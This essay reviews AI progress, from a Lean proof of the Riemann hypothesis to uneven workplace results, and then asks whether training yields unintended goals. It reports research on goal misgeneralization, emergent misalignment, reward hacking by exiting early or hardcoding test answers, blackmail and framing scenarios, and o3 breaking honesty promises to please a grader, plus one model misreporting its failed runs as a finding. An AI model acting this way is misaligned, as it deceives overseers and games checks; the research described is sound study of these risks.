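In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it limits how far the number of primes up to any point can be from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis guarantees that the error there is at most about 550, and it gives a similar guarantee for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

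Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that by the next day, independent mathematicians had run several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that every step was valid.

Nobody had the answer to either problem, so nobody could have trained a model on it. Both results therefore required skills learned on solved problems to carry over to unsolved ones. But those problems are much more alike than tracking antelope and proving theorems are.

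Even here, the check does not cover everything mathematicians want, because they value a proof partly for explaining why a theorem is true. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge published only the code, with no ordinary paper giving the argument. A person who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to finish it. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but cannot measure how much anyone would learn from it, so training a model only to pass the check does not reward it for producing proofs that people can follow.

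### Uneven results elsewhere

AI systems do less well at work that is harder to score. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65 per cent of these standards on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

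In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

Results for newer models are similar. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. But Epoch removes tasks that models can already do, so its test makes them look worse than a fair sample of the work would. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work.

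Freelance work shows a similar gap, though it is closing quickly. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on projects in areas such as architecture, video and graphic design. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and on 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. If models improve this fast at work that needs human judges, the difficulty of scoring work may slow progress without preventing it.

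Models also have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, divides Epoch's general index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If a single general ability determined every score, the better model would lead in both subjects. The differences are small but are what one would expect if companies put their effort into different things.

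Ease of checking does not fully explain why AI systems do better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, perform in the company's research. From August to mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run trained models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives both figures.

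It is surprising that the agents did worse on the coding tasks, because engineers can test whether code works, whereas spotting a problem in a training run often takes judgement. The coding tasks may have been longer, or may have required the agents to understand a large existing system. Length clearly matters, since in October the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had risen since March, from 23 and 13 per cent, though OpenAI warns that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over.

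### Why mathematics went so well

One explanation for AI's success in mathematics is that training selects directly for mathematical ability. Others are that feedback is easy to get in large quantities, that developers use enormous amounts of computing power, and that models start from what human mathematicians have already written.

The first two are hard to separate, because developers can select directly for an ability only if they can tell when a system has shown it. In mathematics, they can check this millions of times without asking a person. They could also select for good research plans by asking experts to rate them, but experts are slow and expensive and often disagree. Unreliable ratings slow selection in much the same way as in the breeders' formula, where a trait improves slowly if what the breeder can measure is a poor guide to an animal's genes.

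Computing power could account for a large part of the result too. Cotra estimates that OpenAI used about 900 times as many operations to train GPT-6 Astra as a human brain performs in 32 years. A system trained with this much computing power might surpass people even if its training were no better suited to mathematics than human evolution was. Developers can also run many copies of a model on one problem, so a success may be one attempt among many that failed.

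The models also drew on centuries of human mathematics, including mathematicians' choice of problems. Alpöge, an expert in number theory, also worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. This does not make the proof less impressive, since other mathematicians had the same literature and had not found one. But the proof does not show what a model could do without that earlier work.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving three copies of the same model equal amounts of further training compute. One copy would learn to predict mathematical text, another would learn by solving problems with checkable answers, and the third would learn from ratings of its solutions. If the copy trained on checkable problems improved much more than the one trained on text, neither computing nor the human literature could explain the difference. The comparison between GPT-4 and o1 suggests such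 a difference, but those models differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

### How far people are from the ceiling

The results in mathematics show that people were well short of what is possible. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and Erdős's conjecture had stood for 80, before a system that people were able to build found the proofs.

They do not show that people fell short because natural selection neglected mathematics. If neglect were the main reason for AI's lead, AI systems should surpass people more easily at abilities that selection neglected than at those it favoured. Formal proof fits this prediction, as does Moravec's observation that seeing and moving are harder for computers than they look. But formal proof is also easy to check, so it would fit equally well if feedback were the main reason.

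Two other abilities help to separate the effect of feedback from that of evolutionary neglect. Selection strongly favoured recognising faces, yet neural networks now do it very well, and a program can easily check whether a network has named the right person. Our ancestors had no need to plan experiments on AI models, yet the models in Epoch's tests did this badly, and the quality of a plan is hard to score. These cases suggest, though there are only two of them, that feedback does more than neglect to determine where AI succeeds first. Neglect could still explain why people are weak at mathematics while feedback explains why machines are strong at it.

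We also can't learn much from these results about the limits of brains like ours. A large part of the machines' advantage may come from patience and accuracy. If a mathematician made only one mistake in every million lines, a proof as long as Alpöge's would still contain about seventeen mistakes, and any one of them could ruin it. Claude had Lean to catch its mistakes and never got tired. A brain that used as little energy as ours and learned for only a few decades might be able to do much better mathematics than people do now, or only slightly better.

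## From unintended abilities to unintended goals

Developers can test whether a model can multiply by giving it multiplication problems, and if it gets a million of them right, it can. They can't test what it wants in the same way, because a model that behaves helpfully a million times may be doing so for a reason that would lead it to behave quite differently in other circumstances. (Here, a model "wants" something if it acts to bring it about in a range of situations, whether or not it has feelings about it.) Engineers have an advantage over natural selection because they can select directly for what they value, but this advantage is therefore less secure for goals than for abilities.

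Natural selection left people bad at long multiplication and wanting many things besides descendants, but neither fact implies the other. A man who wanted only descendants would still struggle to multiply two four-digit numbers. Human rod cells work at a physical limit, yet people also use their eyes for goals other than having descendants, such as picking out ice cream. When GPT-4 failed to decode a cipher with a shift of 12, it lacked a skill, and the failure is no reason to think it was trying to do something else.

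### The argument from human goals

People who expect AI systems to acquire unintended goals often argue from the human case:

1. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants.
2. It did so partly by giving them desires for things such as sweet food, sex and status, which tended to lead to descendants in ancestral conditions.
3. Conditions have changed, and people who understand how reproduction works still follow these desires. They eat ice cream and use contraception.
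4. Training an AI system on some objective X resembles natural selection, because it keeps whatever produces good results during training.
5. So training on X need not produce a system that wants X.

The first premise requires only that reproductive success affected which variants spread, not that selection maximised fitness. The next two describe people as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. Because the conclusion is only a "need not" claim, one good example could support it, provided that AI training resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.

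Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known current statement of the argument. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay in the book's online supplement, explains it with squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to hide nuts. Hiding them as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would require a brain that understands winter, and its ancestors had to survive many winters without one. Gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour at the time. Developers who reward a model for answers that users like may give it something like an urge to flatter, which persists even when flattery harms the user.

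Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system with such drives to pursue something people would find pointless, and to cause human extinction as a side effect. This prediction is much stronger than the conclusion above, which leaves open how far the system's goals would be from X.

### Learned optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument its technical form. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches for good parameters, and it may produce a network that is also an optimiser, such as one that plans routes. Hubinger and colleagues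 call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Developers write only the objective they train it on, and it learns the objective it searches by during training.

If the network always finds the best behaviour by its own objective, then training amounts to

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathrm{E}\big[O_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathrm{E}\big[O_{\text{learned}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

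Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for how it behaves, and E for an average over situations. The network chooses its behaviour according to its learned objective, and training selects parameters according to how well that behaviour scores on the developers' objective. The learned objective affects the score only through behaviour, so two learned objectives that lead to the same behaviour throughout training score the same.

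Suppose that developers train a system to reach the door of a maze, and that every door in training is red. In 1,000 mazes, a system that wants doors and a system that wants red things both succeed 1,000 times. If 20 of the mazes had a blue door and a red object somewhere else, the system that wants red things would succeed only 980 times, and training could tell the two apart. (The mazes come from Hubinger and colleagues, but the numbers are only an illustration.)

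Some learned objectives would go wrong only when a new option appeared. A cleaning robot with the objective of sweeping dusty floors would do a good job until it learned to scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two alignment problems. *Outer alignment* fails when the training objective differs from what the developers want, and *inner alignment* fails when the learned objective differs from the training objective. Contraception illustrates a failure of inner alignment if we treat reproductive success as the training objective.

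They describe evolution as an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny, so their case depends mainly on the reasoning about behaviour. That reasoning shows that unintended goals are possible, but not how common they are. A network may not search according to any objective, and if it does, the intended objective may be the easiest to learn.

### Was fitness ever the target?

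Kaj Sotala rejects the first premise, at least as people usually word it, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and breeds from all of the pale moths, 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the dark ones. The gene variant for paleness rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent of all copies of the gene, and each copy of it leaves, on average, about 1.4 times as many copies as each copy of the variant for darkness. She was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly, so it would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness.

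Sotala thinks the same is true of natural selection. It favoured people who wanted sex and children, looked after their children and cared about much else, and people are still like this. Contraception is less of a break with the past than it seems, because foragers have long limited family size, sometimes by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended that way. In a 2022 survey, 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them. If training an AI system to care about people is like selecting humans to care about their offspring, the human case suggests that the system would keep caring as it became more capable.

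One reader of Sotala's essay objected that birds, unlike the breeder, had no fixed preference for a colour. Dark moths were harder to see when factories produced a lot of soot, and pale ones became harder to see as the air got cleaner, so survival and reproduction explain why the favoured colour changed. Another reader thought infanticide was a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. This reader added that a man can have hundreds of children with little effort by donating sperm, but hardly anyone tries. Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them.

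That answer is correct, but the argument from human goals would also lead us to expect it. Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, that a goal which served some purpose in training may stop serving it when conditions change. He objects to a stronger version, that the human record gives good reason to expect behaviour almost unrelated to the original purpose.

Even unchanged goals can lead to very new behaviour. One reader gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. For most of history nobody could have eradicated a disease, and the people who eventually did were driven by the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death that people had always had. Sotala replied that an ancient listener would have understood the wish to end the disease and perhaps cheered the doctors, so we might also welcome what an AI system did if its goals carried over in this way.

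It might, if training had given it the right goals to begin with. Sotala's comparison assumes that developers can select for caring, but they actually select for behaviour that scores well. Caring about people could produce that behaviour, and so could wanting their approval.

### Genes, brains and gradient descent

Pope objects to the fourth premise. Natural selection changes genes, genes influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and the brain forms its goals from a lifetime of experience. Selection therefore affects human goals very indirectly. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters that an AI system thinks with, so Pope considers it much more like a person's learning than like evolution. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly noted that evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, whereas deep learning sets each parameter directly.

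Pope adds that selection could not have made people want inclusive fitness. None of our ancestors had the concept, so they did not differ in how much they cared about it, and selection had nothing to act on. A language model's training data, by contrast, includes a great deal of text about what people want from AI systems.

If human learning is the better comparison, it is more encouraging than evolution, though not entirely. People tend to value the sorts of things they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs does not want a world without them, and probably still wouldn't after becoming much more powerful. But Pope grants that most people would refuse to press a button that gave their brain the greatest possible reward and killed a family member. Although reward shaped what they want, they don't want reward above everything else. The fifth step of the argument therefore still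 holds under this comparison, but the expectation of bizarre goals looks weaker.

Developers can adjust a system's parameters directly, but this also does not let them set its goals directly. Gradient descent calculates its adjustments from a score of the system's behavior, so even precise adjustments cannot by themselves separate a desire for doors from a desire for red things when both produce the same behavior in training. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* applies this to language models. Much of their training data fits "do what is really helpful" and "do what makes people say you are being helpful" equally well. A model trained on text about what humans want could come to share those goals, but its training text also describes how developers score models, so it could come to pursue high scores instead.

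### Breeding dogs and training models

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare AI development to domestication. They respond to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition between AI systems amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish, power-seeking systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and has produced many meek and obedient animals because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI companies still decide which models to copy, release and withdraw, so by this test their models are domesticated.

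This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it is less effective against the argument from human goals, which does not depend on selection being blind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers are like natural selection rather than an engineer, because they keep whatever behaves well without knowing how it works. A dog breeder does much the same. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and a goal is not an external trait. Breeders who selected the individual hens that laid best also got hens that killed one another, so even deliberate selection can produce unwanted behaviour.

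Domestication works well for dogs partly because a dog doesn't know what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that does know, and that hides its selfishness to pass. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair point about natural selection, and they leave other kinds of deception aside. But a system could acquire an unintended goal as the maze system did, because training never distinguished that goal from the intended one. It could then have a reason to hide that goal.

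Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that the results could be very dangerous if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers first produced clear examples of unintended goals in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program still ran skilfully to the end and mostly ignored the coin.

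The scores are hard to interpret because a character running to the right will often bump into the coin by chance. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program trained in this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline program. Greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. The program did not seek out the coin, and kept running to the right after passing it.

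Langosco and colleagues found that the program did much better if just 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for a program to find them anywhere in new levels. A maze experiment required more variation. A program that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner even after training with the cheese in various places near it, until the researchers made the area quite large.

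Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is closer to the human taste for sugar, which evolved when our ancestors seldom had too much of it. The program needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys.

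These programs were small, and "goal" may overstate what they learned. A reader of Sotala's essay argued that a program is behaving very consistently if it spent its training going to the top right corner and then goes there again. Langosco and colleagues claim only that their programs act as if they were pursuing a different reward. The experiments still show that skill can carry over to a new situation while the intended aim does not, even when the reward was exactly right.

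### When training rewards cheating

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write insecure computer code without mentioning the flaws began to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Few people would have predicted this from the human case. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this *emergent misalignment* disappeared. Other narrow training has similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

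Training can also have this effect when it rewards a model for cheating on tests, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and the instructions included hints about both tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time by the end of training.

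Jose and Stastny then put the model in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it was an assistant at a trading firm and could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. Models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse overall than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

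One change to the instructions prevented this. In some runs, Jose and Stastny told the model during training that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models cheated too, but they scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same in both sets of runs, so the reward alone did not determine what else the model learned. It also mattered whether cheating meant breaking the rules. (Satvik Golechha and colleagues, in a separate replication, found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the method may not work for every model.)

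Changing what the model said about cheating did not prevent misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. It then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating runs without the documents.

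Cheating is also easy to introduce and hard to prevent. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that if 1 per cent of the examples a model imitates contain cheating, the model can return to cheating in later reinforcement learning and begin to cheat on other kinds of task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that first training a model to have a good character did not stop it from cheating once cheating was rewarded.

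Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces them to a pattern of internal activity, in effect a ready-made character, that exists before the narrow training begins. Blocking this pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a copy of the model that had not had the narrow training produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent. This suggests that the model had learned from human text which kinds of behaviour go together, so rewarding one brought out the others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, and warns that the measured rates change substantially with the judge and the threshold. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the differences between models that the same researchers tested in the same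 way.

### Following the grader

A goal that fits the training objective perfectly would be the hardest to detect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for models that aim at whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores their work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that cares about the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader. Stating what the grader rewards in the instructions might not work, because a capable model could recognise the test and answer accordingly.

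The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other said the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training.

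| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, o3 also increasingly followed the coding style the grader supposedly preferred as training went on, while its response to other people's preferences changed comparatively little. Training a second model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

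The argument from human goals does not predict this. A person who resembled the late version of o3 would want as many descendants as possible, and would change their whole way of life if they learned of a better way to have them. Humans instead came to want things that once correlated with reproductive success, much as the CoinRun program learned to move right. The late version of o3 seems to have learned to follow something close to the training objective, which was a proxy for what its developers wanted. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, that is closer to a failure of outer alignment. The test also cannot show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

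Since these versions had no safety training, they may differ a good deal from the models that companies release. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement helps users, but we can't infer from it which goal a model has learned, because a model that followed the grader would also stop cheating once it believed that graders punish cheating.

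### Do the experiments outweigh the analogy?

The experiments now provide much better evidence than human evolution does that training on X need not produce a system that wants X, and they are enough to support the claim without the evolutionary case. They use gradient descent, so Pope's objection does not apply to them. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the position of a coin or a sentence in the instructions, and run the training again, whereas humans evolved only once.

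The experiments also give developers more useful guidance than evolution does. Evolution gives them reason to expect that goals will drift away from the criterion when conditions change, but not that a model might pursue the criterion too faithfully, or that calling cheating acceptable might make a model behave better elsewhere. Both effects depend on the model having learned from human text, which has no counterpart in evolution.

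The experiments do not directly test the prediction that a system far more capable than people would have goals we find alien. They involve small games, tests that researchers broke on purpose and unfinished models, and none involves a system that its developers could no longer correct. Human history does include a large growth in capability, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it. But it is a single case, and its evidence is mixed, since most people use contraception at some time but most also still want children. Repeating the grader test on finished models, after safety training and at several levels of capability, would give better evidence of how their goals are changing.
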